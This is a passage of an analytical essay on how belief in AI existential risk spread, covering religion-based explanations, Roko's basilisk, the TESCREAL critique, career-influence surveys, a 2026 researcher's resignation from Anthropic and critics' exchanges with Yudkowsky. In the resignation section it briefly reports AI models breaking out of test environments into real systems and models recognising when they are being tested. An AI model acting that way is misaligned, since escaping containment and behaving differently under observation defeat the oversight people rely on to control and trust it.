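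James Hughes, the transhumanist who had advised the movement to talk more about safety, allowed for this difference in his version. He wrote a chapter on millennial thinking, the expectation that a perfect age is near, for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Some Christians have expected God to destroy a corrupt world before the perfect age begins, while others have thought that people must build that age themselves. Friendly AI is closer to the second belief but keeps the threat of destruction from the first.

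Hughes regarded the millennial impulse as ancient and universal, and found it in many expectations that people consider scientific. He thought believers in a coming catastrophe can push slow institutions to prepare for a real one, but are also prone to errors of judgement and need to keep questioning themselves. The book also had two chapters by Yudkowsky, so people worried about AI were evidently willing to print the comparison next to their own arguments.

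### An anthropologist among the believers

Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, run by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded. About 50 or 60 people came, roughly four men for every woman. Singler joined a discussion group for newcomers and heard speakers who wanted to use technology to end suffering, first by adjusting human moods and eventually by changing humans into something else. One speaker told the audience, mostly students and young academics, that writing journal articles wasn't enough.

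The society was looking for a single rule that could guide all other ethical decisions. When Singler suggested that this ultimate good sounded rather like a god, its members strongly denied it. She still thought they were drawing on religious language, perhaps without noticing.

Singler read discussions on LessWrong without joining in. She contrasted them with posts on Twitter, where people responded to a video of a leaping robot with jokes about the *Terminator* films. LessWrong's members wrote long philosophical arguments, but she found fears in them similar to those in the jokes. She called the mood of the conference "existential hope" and that of the forum "existential despair", and thought anxiety lay behind both.

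To explain anxiety about AI, Singler adapted an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Singler proposed that AI disturbs people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect one.

Her fieldwork usefully records how believers talk, but it can't show why they believe. Someone convinced by the arguments would also be anxious and urge others to act. The conference wasn't mainly about Friendly AI, and a forum shows only what its members chose to post.

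### Roko's basilisk

Singler's best-known example is a thought experiment that a LessWrong member called Roko posted in 2010. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would do so much good that any delay in building it costs lives.
2. It would therefore want people in its past to have hurried.
3. It can't reach back in time, but people who expect it to punish those who knew about it and didn't help have a reason to help now.
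4. It might therefore carry out such punishments, even on the dead, by simulating them and tormenting the copies.
5. People who have never heard the argument are safe, because a threat can't influence anyone who doesn't know about it.

Reading the argument is therefore supposed to put the reader in danger, so it is named after the basilisk, a mythical creature that could kill with a stare. The fourth step is very weak. Once the machine exists, it can't change what anyone did earlier, so it gains nothing by punishing them. Roko's argument works only if the machine would carry out a pointless threat because people had predicted long before that it would, and if those people could predict this reliably.

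Roko's argument closely resembles Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness has infinite expected value and so outweighs any finite sacrifice. The same reasoning applies to avoiding endless punishment. The standard objection to Pascal also works against Roko. A god might punish people who believe out of self-interest, just as a machine might punish people who help build the basilisk. With infinite stakes on both sides, the calculation no longer favours either choice.

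Singler's paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), treats the episode as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of thought among people who consider themselves secular. LessWrong's members were openly atheist and often scornful of believers, yet some of them discussed a future machine as a being that could judge them. A few said they had heard the same story in Sunday school. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further and counts Roko as a "literal" example of religious belief.

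Singler's conference abstract *Don't read this post* (2016) opens with Yudkowsky's warning that Roko's post, which he deleted, had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Roko's basilisk*, people later dismissed reports of panicked users as exaggerated or unimportant. Critics also accused the community of using the basilisk to frighten people into donating, and some compared this to the medieval Church selling indulgences. Singler recorded the accusation but named nobody who donated out of fear. The episode shows that atheists can reinvent an old religious argument and that some of them will recognise it as one. It is poor evidence of how Friendly AI spread, since nobody has shown that the basilisk recruited many people.

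### Resemblance and cause

How religious these ideas look depends heavily on the definition of religion. Geraci used the historian David Chidester's definition, that religion is working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By that standard, anyone who discusses superhuman machines is doing something religious, perhaps even a sceptic who thinks they are impossible. Geraci and Robinson similarly wrote that engineers who promise immortal minds in machines "have engaged in religious work". That may well be true of promising immortality, but it is harder to say of warning that a machine might pursue the wrong goal.

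Warnings about avoidable disasters also tend to resemble each other. Climate scientists describe a harmful present, a coming crisis and a duty to act before it is too late, but they base their warnings on measurements rather than scripture. To show that religion made people believe in AI risk, researchers would need to find that people with a certain religious background are easier to convince than others who hear the same arguments.

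The nearest thing to such evidence is LessWrong's 2016 survey, which Singler cited. About 84% of respondents held no religious views, but only 30% came from nonreligious families. Many members had therefore probably given up their childhood religion, and Friendly AI might have replaced it for some of them. But many atheists from religious families don't worry about superintelligence.

### The seven ideologies of TESCREAL

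TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, introduced it in 2023 and published the full argument in *First Monday* in 2024. Torres wrote in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that little in AI "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework".

The paper is mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal. The paper also covers fear of AI, because Gebru and Torres think the people who fear AGI and the people who long for it share an ideology. The table draws on the organisation Globaia's digest of the paper.

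| Movement | Central idea | Some of the people linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should take humans beyond their biological limits | Bostrom, Pearce, More |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, helped by free markets | More, Morrow, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
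| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI matters enormously | Yudkowsky, Alexander, Tallinn, Thiel |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom, Moskovitz |
| Longtermism | The welfare of people in the far future matters enormously | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Musk |

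The leading figures clearly overlap. Bostrom appears in four of the seven rows and Yudkowsky in three, and at least one of them appears in every row except cosmism. That row lists Goertzel, who once worked for the Singularity Institute.

Shared leaders don't prove that ordinary members share the whole set of beliefs. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said he has never met a cosmist. Personal ties don't show what persuaded people.

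Torres has extended the argument to the AI companies. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone, and Altman apparently took this as a reason to start a company. This supports a claim in the ideology account. *Whose Safety?*, which draws on Gebru and Torres, argues that fear of an AI apocalypse hasn't stopped believers from building AGI and makes them want to build it first.

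### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. That historical claim needs its own evidence. They also say that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test.

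They begin with Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In their view, modern transhumanism is a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose improvements that governments once tried to impose. They also cite more recent material:

- In 1996, leading members of the Extropians list ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the press would call transhumanists racists or neo-Nazis.
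- In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people partly by IQ. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, an IQ of 100 would have cost a candidate points. People working on AI got the highest scores, and people working on poverty or climate change got low ones.

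The link to Huxley is the weakest part of this case. He was a prominent supporter of both transhumanism and eugenics, but that doesn't explain why a reader of LessWrong in 2010 began to worry about AI. The argument that a machine might have the wrong goals doesn't depend on any claim about heredity.

The later examples matter more because they concern people and organisations that helped spread the idea. They are fair evidence that some of these communities were preoccupied with intelligence, which may have made a story about superintelligence especially attractive to them. The scoring system would also have rewarded people for choosing AI if it had affected hiring or funding, but the digest describes only a test.

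### Opponents under one label

The most detailed reply, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, appeared in a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan granted that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect AI to change everything and think that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars, even though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

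Brennan complained that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argued that the quarrel over priorities is mostly about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years, not on their philosophy.

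Torres thinks the bundle holds together despite the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Religion News Service's *RNS Morning Report* (2026) describes Torres's view that the split between those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it is "familial". People who share an ideology can disagree, but this reply makes the ideology account difficult to test, because both agreement and opposition count in its favour. The reply is also awkward because, as Brennan pointed out, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the most important practical question.

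Hughes accepted that transhumanists can think like millennialists, but he rejects TESCREAL altogether. He and Eli Sennesh called it a left-wing conspiracy theory and argued that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. Other critics of the movement also avoid treating it as uniform. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attacks existential risk studies and effective altruism for mixing religious longing, science fiction and the interests of technology companies, but says neither is "monolithic".

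The political theorist Apolline Taillandier has examined these differences most closely. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she studied mainly American writing from the 1960s onward about freezing the dead, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three ideas of how a posthuman future would come about, which she called Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. In the Promethean one, individuals free to remake themselves drive history. In the spontaneous one, markets that organise knowledge do, and in the scalar one, it is the rational adding-up of people's interests over the long term.

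In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier describes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future, ranging from revolutionary change to the preservation of intelligence and civilisation. These visions partly conflict, since someone who trusts markets to find the best future has little reason to want a committee to approve an AI's design. The Extropians had wanted growth without limits, but by the time existential risk became a field of study, the priority was to avoid losing everything.

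Taillandier's work is evidence against the claim that a single ideology was handed down intact, though ideology may still have played a part. She places all three futures within attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War. They therefore share a political background, but one very different from eugenics.

### Whether an origin can discredit an idea

Some critics use these histories both to explain the belief and to reject it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes AI ethics researchers who think the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research.

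The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure, and other chemists could test the idea regardless of how he got it.

Tracing ideas to religious origins can also discredit almost anyone. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and mid-twentieth century. If religious origins were enough to refute Yudkowsky's ideas, they would also refute Gebru and Torres's criticism.

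During the public alarm about AI in September 2026, the journalist Josh Marshall published *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* in Talking Points Memo. He called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, or "ERL", a mix of absurd ideas, and it gave him pause that so many people who feared AI belonged to that world. But he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

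His hesitation was also reasonable, because the origins of a belief matter to anyone who takes it on trust. Readers who have checked the whole argument can ignore who made it, as Yudkowsky's essay on authority explained. But someone who believes in AI risk because a thousand clever people do needs to know why those people believe it, since their agreement is very weak evidence if they were mostly looking for a new religion.

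Geraci used origins in this more limited way in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he noted that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses. That record is a sensible reason to doubt a prophecy one hasn't examined, but it can't show that a particular machine is safe. His examples of what machines could do, such as answering email, are also now badly out of date.

Some of Grba's criticisms do not depend on the believers' background, so people can make progress debating them without discussing eugenics or the Book of Revelation. He objects that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* never explains how a superintelligent machine would come about, and that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom could answer the second objection by saying that the machine would seek power as a means to its goal rather than as an end.

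### What each account predicts

If religion explains the belief, people's religious upbringing should affect whether they accept the same arguments, and AI risk should appeal most to those who want meaning or hope of survival. The idea should also spread less easily in countries without an apocalyptic tradition, even among people who have read the same books. None of the other accounts predicts this.

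If the ideology account is right, people who fear AI should also tend to favour human enhancement, settling space and giving great weight to future generations, and people outside these networks should seldom come to fear AI. A survey could test this fairly cheaply by asking about each belief separately. Brennan thinks many people accept one belief without the others but gives no figures. Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google also fits the account badly, unless he turns out to hold the other beliefs.

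Explanations based on argument, deference and money make different predictions. If argument matters most, believers should change their minds when the evidence changes, whatever their upbringing or politics. If believers are deferring to leaders, they should follow when those leaders change course. If donors keep the belief going, it should weaken when the grants stop. A religious or ideological commitment could outlast all of these changes, because believers would still need what it gives them.

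Yudkowsky's history is hard to classify. He kept his early expectation of a sudden, total transformation, as the religion account would predict, but after years of argument he gave up his confidence that it would be good.

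## How people came to hold these beliefs

Yudkowsky changed his mind on public mailing lists, so anyone can read what he thought at each stage. Very few of the people who later agreed with him left such a record, so researchers mostly have to ask them what happened. Their answers matter because rival accounts disagree about what won them over, which might have been a good argument, friends they trusted, or a career that came with the belief.

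### What people in the field remember

Open Philanthropy has asked in some detail. In 2020 and again in 2023, it surveyed people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. Asya, who works on the team that ran both surveys, published some of the 2023 results after the funder had become Coefficient Giving. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies and of research and policy organisations, as well as promising people at the start of their careers. One question asked them to name the four most important influences on their career, without giving them a list to choose from. Common answers included:

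| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

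People named groups, advisers and events more often than books and essays. At most 101 people, or 31%, named any of the six authors, and that assumes nobody named more than one. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding, which is probably the best single figure in favour of the funding account.

The team ran the surveys partly to find out whether its own grants had worked, and Asya cites the results to persuade more people to do this kind of recruiting. The open-ended question made it harder for the team to steer the answers, but its staff still had to sort them into categories, a process Asya calls somewhat subjective.

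The categories also combine influences that the rival accounts treat separately. A student group may give its members a reading list, most of their friends and an introduction to an employer. 80,000 Hours publishes both long arguments about AI risk and job advertisements. The table has no row for friends or partners, though some respondents named a partner. It also puts all of Yudkowsky's writing in one row, without separating his essays from his fiction, and doesn't show how many of the respondents who named Bostrom meant *Superintelligence*.

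Most importantly, the question was about careers. Singer is a philosopher best known for writing about poverty and animals, and the people who named him are very unlikely to have learned from him that a machine might destroy humanity. He may have convinced them that they ought to do something useful with their lives before they decided what to do.

The EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, has found that personal contacts and 80,000 Hours are among the most common ways into effective altruism. This evidence is limited because many respondents don't work on AI.

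### Eight careers

Asya also asked some people whose work seemed especially valuable how they came to do it, and published eight of their stories as summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These people were hand-picked, but their stories show the order of events, which the percentages don't.

Two of the eight were worried before they met anyone in the field. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well. He didn't know that anybody was working on it. Adam had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but didn't expect to live to see it. He joined a reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he grew more convinced that the problem was urgent. He could truthfully tell a survey that a university group had been a major influence,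 but he had the basic idea before he joined, and his sense of urgency came partly from the progress in language models.

In other stories, someone else chose the book whose argument may have convinced the reader. In 2015 somebody handed Marius a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week at university. He trained in machine learning to work on AI safety and later founded Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Gabe received *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, when he started at Harvard, and then joined a handful of students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss it.

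Catherine made friends at Oxford who worried about AI and "argued with them a bunch", which is similar to how the communities themselves think people are persuaded. Aric attended a workshop on AI risk in 2022 and left persuaded that the subject mattered, but less convinced that theoretical work on alignment was the way to approach it.

Asya guesses that workshops and similar events mainly get people to act. Someone who has been reading about AI risk online with detachment meets people their own age who are changing careers, and starts to seriously consider it too. If this is right, much of the money has turned people who already half believed into full-time workers, and has created fewer new believers than the 60% figure suggests.

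### Harry Potter as a way in

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry is raised by a scientist and investigates magic by experiment. It became one of his most widely read works. In LessWrong's surveys in the early 2010s, a substantial minority of respondents said they had found the site through the story. Donors have thought it useful enough to pay for free copies.

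The story teaches some of the same lessons about reasoning as the Sequences but has almost nothing to do with AI. A reader who enjoys it is likely to look for the author's other work, so it can bring people into the community without convincing them of anything about AI. This seems to have happened to Ryan, one of Asya's eight. He read the fan fiction and LessWrong in high school, but he didn't expect human-level AI any time soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. By then he was helping to run a student group. His concerns moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then, after he read *The Precipice*, to AI.

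This counts against the insiders' account but doesn't refute it. People who arrive because they love a novel are already fond of its author, which makes it harder for them to judge his arguments. But Ryan took several years to adopt the belief, and affection alone would presumably have persuaded him sooner.

### An experiment with essays

Choosing at random who reads an argument is a better way to find out whether it persuades people. Scott Alexander tried this in 2016 with readers of his blog, *Slate Star Codex*. He assigned volunteers to different essays, some of which argued for worrying about AI, then asked how concerned they were, and asked again about a month later. The essays apparently raised concern, and some of the effect seems to have lasted.

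People who choose to read about AI risk differ from those who don't, a problem no survey of believers can avoid. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the essays. The volunteers also gained no friends or salary by agreeing.

However, these readers already followed a rationalist blogger who took AI risk seriously, and many had probably seen the arguments before. Some may have trusted any essay he gave them. The result therefore supports only the modest claim that a written argument alone can shift the opinions of sympathetic people. Answering a questionnaire a month later is also a much smaller commitment than changing careers.

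### Two donors

Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were both rich before they took an interest in AI risk, so the prospect of a job could not have drawn either of them to it.

Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, when he was looking for something to do after Skype, and was impressed enough to ask for a meeting. They talked for several hours in California, before DeepMind existed. He must therefore have had at least some of his concern about AI before he invested in that company, though press reports have traced it to the investment. His large gifts to the Singularity Institute came after the meeting.

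Musk seems to have first heard the idea from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who suggested to him around 2012 that a dangerous AI could follow humans to Mars, where Musk hoped they would have a refuge. Musk invested in DeepMind. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* to his followers online and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Within six months he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million.

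Tallinn and Musk may have been persuaded by argument, since Tallinn found the essays before he knew the essayist and Musk didn't need anyone's approval. But both also had a long private conversation or friendly contact with somebody they had reason to admire, and it's hard to know how much the texts would have influenced them without that. The stories come mostly from the people involved, who told them after becoming well known for holding these views.

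### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the stage of training in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put his audience at more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported 115 million views, a count that can include repeat views by the same person.

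Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had given much the same warning, so its content can't explain the size of the audience. The reach of the message and the politics around it had changed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

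Coxon's post offered readers more testimony than argument. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Senator Bernie Sanders, who promised a bill to pause AI development, repeated the point, saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Anyone the post convinced was relying on what insiders believe, so it matters how the insiders came to believe it.

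In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon already feared AI when he went to work for the AI companies, and that a network skilled at attracting attention helped him time his departure. The popular account is that Coxon, a programmer, became afraid when he saw what he was building. Goertzel isn't a neutral judge, since he has disputed the central argument about Friendly AI since 2001 and wants to build human-level AI himself. But he calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" and describes him as a capable engineer.

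He gives two main pieces of evidence for his case. He says that in 2021, before working on any large language model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. He also says that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

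The scholarship is a second-hand allegation. Goertzel took it from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip", because he thought the records of individual recipients were no longer public. But Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, is public and lists people who received money from a "Long-Term Future Scholarship Program", with the amounts. An award made in 2022 should appear in that return or the previous year's, so either side of the dispute could easily check the allegation.

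Even if the award is real, it is weaker evidence than Goertzel suggests. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* records about $4.8 million for what appears to be the same programme in 2022, enough for roughly 240 awards of that size. Winning one would show that Coxon was interested in the long-term future before he joined OpenAI, but not that anyone told him what to think or had any say in when he resigned four years later.

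Coxon's account is mostly about why he left. He told Mills that he reached his breaking point because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win kept growing. Models that recognise when someone is testing them, once a subject for science fiction, had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. This is consistent with Goertzel's version, since Coxon could have been worried when he joined and quit after what he saw there worried him more.

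Some people suspected the opposite, that such warnings are advertising because they make a company's products sound immensely powerful. Coxon denied this, and his departure from Anthropic was some evidence for his denial, since he left after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, so he kept some financial interest in the industry.

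Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, so his agreement doesn't show that working at an AI company gives these fears to people who didn't already have them.

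The accusation of planning grew in October, when the *Stanford Review*, a student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang wrote that effective altruists had made premeditated use of Coxon's resignation, and made the same charge about a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies called for slowing the automation of AI research. Wang connected the letter to the movement through its organisers' past jobs, donations and forum accounts. These links are evidence that the organisers moved in effective altruist circles, but they can't explain why 1,300 people signed. Even if effective altruists did make use of the resignation, that wouldn't show that they arranged it.

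Coxon told Time that he admired the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, and hoped to do work "in that vein". The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, is one of the forecasters effective altruists defer to most often. At Stanford in November, Coxon called for political pressure on governments to slow AI down (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He also called activism "kind of cringe" and said that most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons.

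At the same event he alleged that some *AI 2027* authors and people at Constellation, a research centre that Coefficient Giving funds, had privately discussed whether a coup led by Anthropic against the US government would benefit the world. Whether or not this is true, it suggests that he knows the network fairly well, as Goertzel supposed. It would also be very odd for a spokesman chosen by the network to say this publicly.

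Goertzel may well be right that Coxon's fear came before the job, but the evidence that other people planned his resignation is much weaker. If Goertzel is right about the fear, Coxon's years inside the companies count for less as an independent discovery of danger. What he saw there is still evidence, though, and other people can ask whether he described it correctly.

### Why asking believers isn't enough

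Coxon got a hearing because he quit over his worries. Someone who joins an AI company worried, gradually stops worrying and stays has no reason to announce it, and reporters don't seek them out. Surveys of people who work on AI safety similarly miss the unconvinced, who have already dropped out through the filter Trammell describes.

A survey of people who work on AI risk can give the wrong impression of which route convinces more people. Suppose 500 people hear about AI risk in student groups and 500 read essays about it alone. The groups convince 100 people and the essays convince 200. Group members know people in the field, so 40% of those convinced find work there, compared with 10% of the convinced readers. A survey of the field would then reach 40 people from the groups and 20 who read the essays. Two-thirds of them would name a group as their way in, although the essays convinced twice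 as many people.

People can also misremember why they came to believe something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered. People who value good reasoning may be especially likely to remember an argument as the cause of a belief when they were persuaded in large part by the friendliness of the person making it. The opposite mistake is also possible, as when a grateful fellow credits a workshop with a decision he had nearly made already.

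In a much better study, researchers could recruit people before they are convinced, when they join a student group or order a free book, and ask how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and why. They would repeat the questions every six months for several years, including with people who drift away. If someone's estimate jumps after they read a book and before they know anybody in the field, the book probably caused the change. If it rises only once their friends are all worried, or after they accept a fellowship, argument looks less important.

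Keen people both read more and apply for more jobs, so the order of events would still leave some doubt about what caused what. A fellowship with too many good applicants could remove much of that doubt by filling its last few places by lottery and tracking those who lost as closely as those who won. Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, much of it to programmes of this kind, and could easily afford such a study.

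People who leave AI safety work might be the most informative. Someone who quits to look after a parent, for example, loses the salary and probably sees much less of their friends in the field. If most such people still fear AI five years later, neither the salary nor the friendships were sustaining their belief.

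## How critics of the leading figures were answered

Someone with no job or friends in the field might still fear AI only because they have never heard a good objection. The communities say this shouldn't happen, because they welcome critics and answer them. Several critics tested this claim between 2007 and 2019. Their cases are well known, but critics whom everyone ignored left few records, so the known cases probably make the communities look more responsive than they were.

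### "Superlative" futurism

Dale Carrico, who has a doctorate in rhetoric, attacked what he called "superlative" futurism on his blog. By this he meant talk that inflates real work in medicine, manufacturing and computing into promises of immortality, limitless wealth and superhuman minds. In 2007 a transhumanist using the pseudonym "Utilitarian" replied in the comments with ten points.

Utilitarian conceded several of these criticisms, agreeing that literal immortality was wildly unlikely, that transhumanists paid too little attention to mainstream scepticism, and that many of them were libertarian dogmatists. But Utilitarian rejected the charge that believers in superintelligence are a religious cult. People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so similar motives don't show whether a belief is sound, and critics still have to examine its substance.

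Another commenter quoted Bertrand Russell's rule that people should act only on what is probably true if being wrong would be utterly disastrous. Under this rule, nobody should burn heretics, even if the theology might be right. The commenter Utilitarian answered that the rule would also forbid giving to malaria research and almost all political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is much closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51.

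Carrico was less patient in this exchange than the believer. He welcomed the long comments and took Bostrom seriously as a thinker, but he called Yudkowsky the "would-be High Priest and guru of a would-be Robot Cult" and wouldn't discuss when superintelligence might arrive until its advocates could say what "intelligent" meant.

Utilitarian concluded that the arguments didn't justify a major change in how they spent their effort. But they found Carrico's attack on the label "transhumanist" useful, and said they avoided the word when using their real name. They also offered to help pay for a formal survey of AI researchers' opinions, which is a good sign in someone defending a belief. However, the exchange took place on Carrico's own site, where nobody risked their standing among transhumanists.

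### The donor who asked why others weren't worried

In August 2010 a LessWrong member called XiXiDu questioned the Singularity Institute (SIAI) on the community's own site, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He could follow much of the reasoning but couldn't tell whether it had a firm basis. The institute's estimates seemed to depend on each other rather than on data, like "a castle in the air". No third party had examined them, yet people were donating considerable sums. He also asked why Hanson, Kurzweil, Drexler, Minsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the Singularity, weren't using all their influence to warn people.

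Yudkowsky was busy preparing for that year's Singularity Summit, but he replied at length and asked other members to find the links. He said XiXiDu apparently hadn't read enough to judge, and referred him to the debate with Hanson. On peer review, he said scientists had no reason to read very long arguments because they gain no prestige from it.

Yudkowsky also argued that most of his predictions were "antipredictions", which sound bold but only deny an unlikely coincidence. Another member's example was that it would be an amazing coincidence if nothing could be much more intelligent than humans. This is a good reason to think superhuman machines are possible, but a weaker guide to how they would behave, because engineers don't choose a design at random from all the minds that could exist.

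A member gave XiXiDu a better answer to his question about others' silence by describing the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at "somewhat more than one-half" and took the possible disasters seriously. But he reported a stigma around the subject, and he probably wouldn't have spoken about it for some time if the institute hadn't invited him to its Summit. Experts' silence is weaker evidence of disagreement if some are embarrassed to speak.

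One supporter, who had provided more than 3% of the institute's operating costs that year, gave unusually frank reasons for donating. He thought the institute would very probably fail, but he had found nobody better after "a long process of elimination". He also wanted something that would save him from death and pain, and he liked having "a tribe like LessWrong". His reasons lend some support to nearly every competing account of how the belief spread.

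Readers disagreed about how Yudkowsky had behaved. One commenter under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* wrote that he had "basically resorted to calling people stupid", and that members who shared XiXiDu's doubts might be right to fear ridicule. Another member complained that people upvoted almost any post that went against the local consensus, and urged everyone to use their downvotes.

Then XiXiDu mentioned that he was a donor and had been promoting the institute all over the web. Yudkowsky apologised for having "misclassified you completely", as he had taken XiXiDu for someone looking for an excuse to do nothing. He explained that he gives such a post much more consideration when it is "the sort of thing said by someone who actually helps". A busy person has to ignore some critics, and this may be a fair way to guess who is sincere. But XiXiDu's questions were just as good before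 he mentioned his donations, and this approach would always exclude a sceptic who had concluded that the institute didn't deserve money.

The post drew more than 500 comments. XiXiDu revised it in January 2011 without changing its conclusions, and by 2012 he was keeping an index of his criticisms. In the same month as XiXiDu's original post, another member had argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that Yudkowsky's claims about his own importance were putting people off the subject and so increasing the danger. In 2014 this critic added a note to a related post, writing that the institute had changed a great deal and that the old criticisms no longer applied, without saying whether they had caused the change.

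### Goertzel asks to see the argument

Goertzel was much better placed to be heard. The institute had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AI project, in 2008, and he was still one of the institute's advisers. He had also held the title of director of research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

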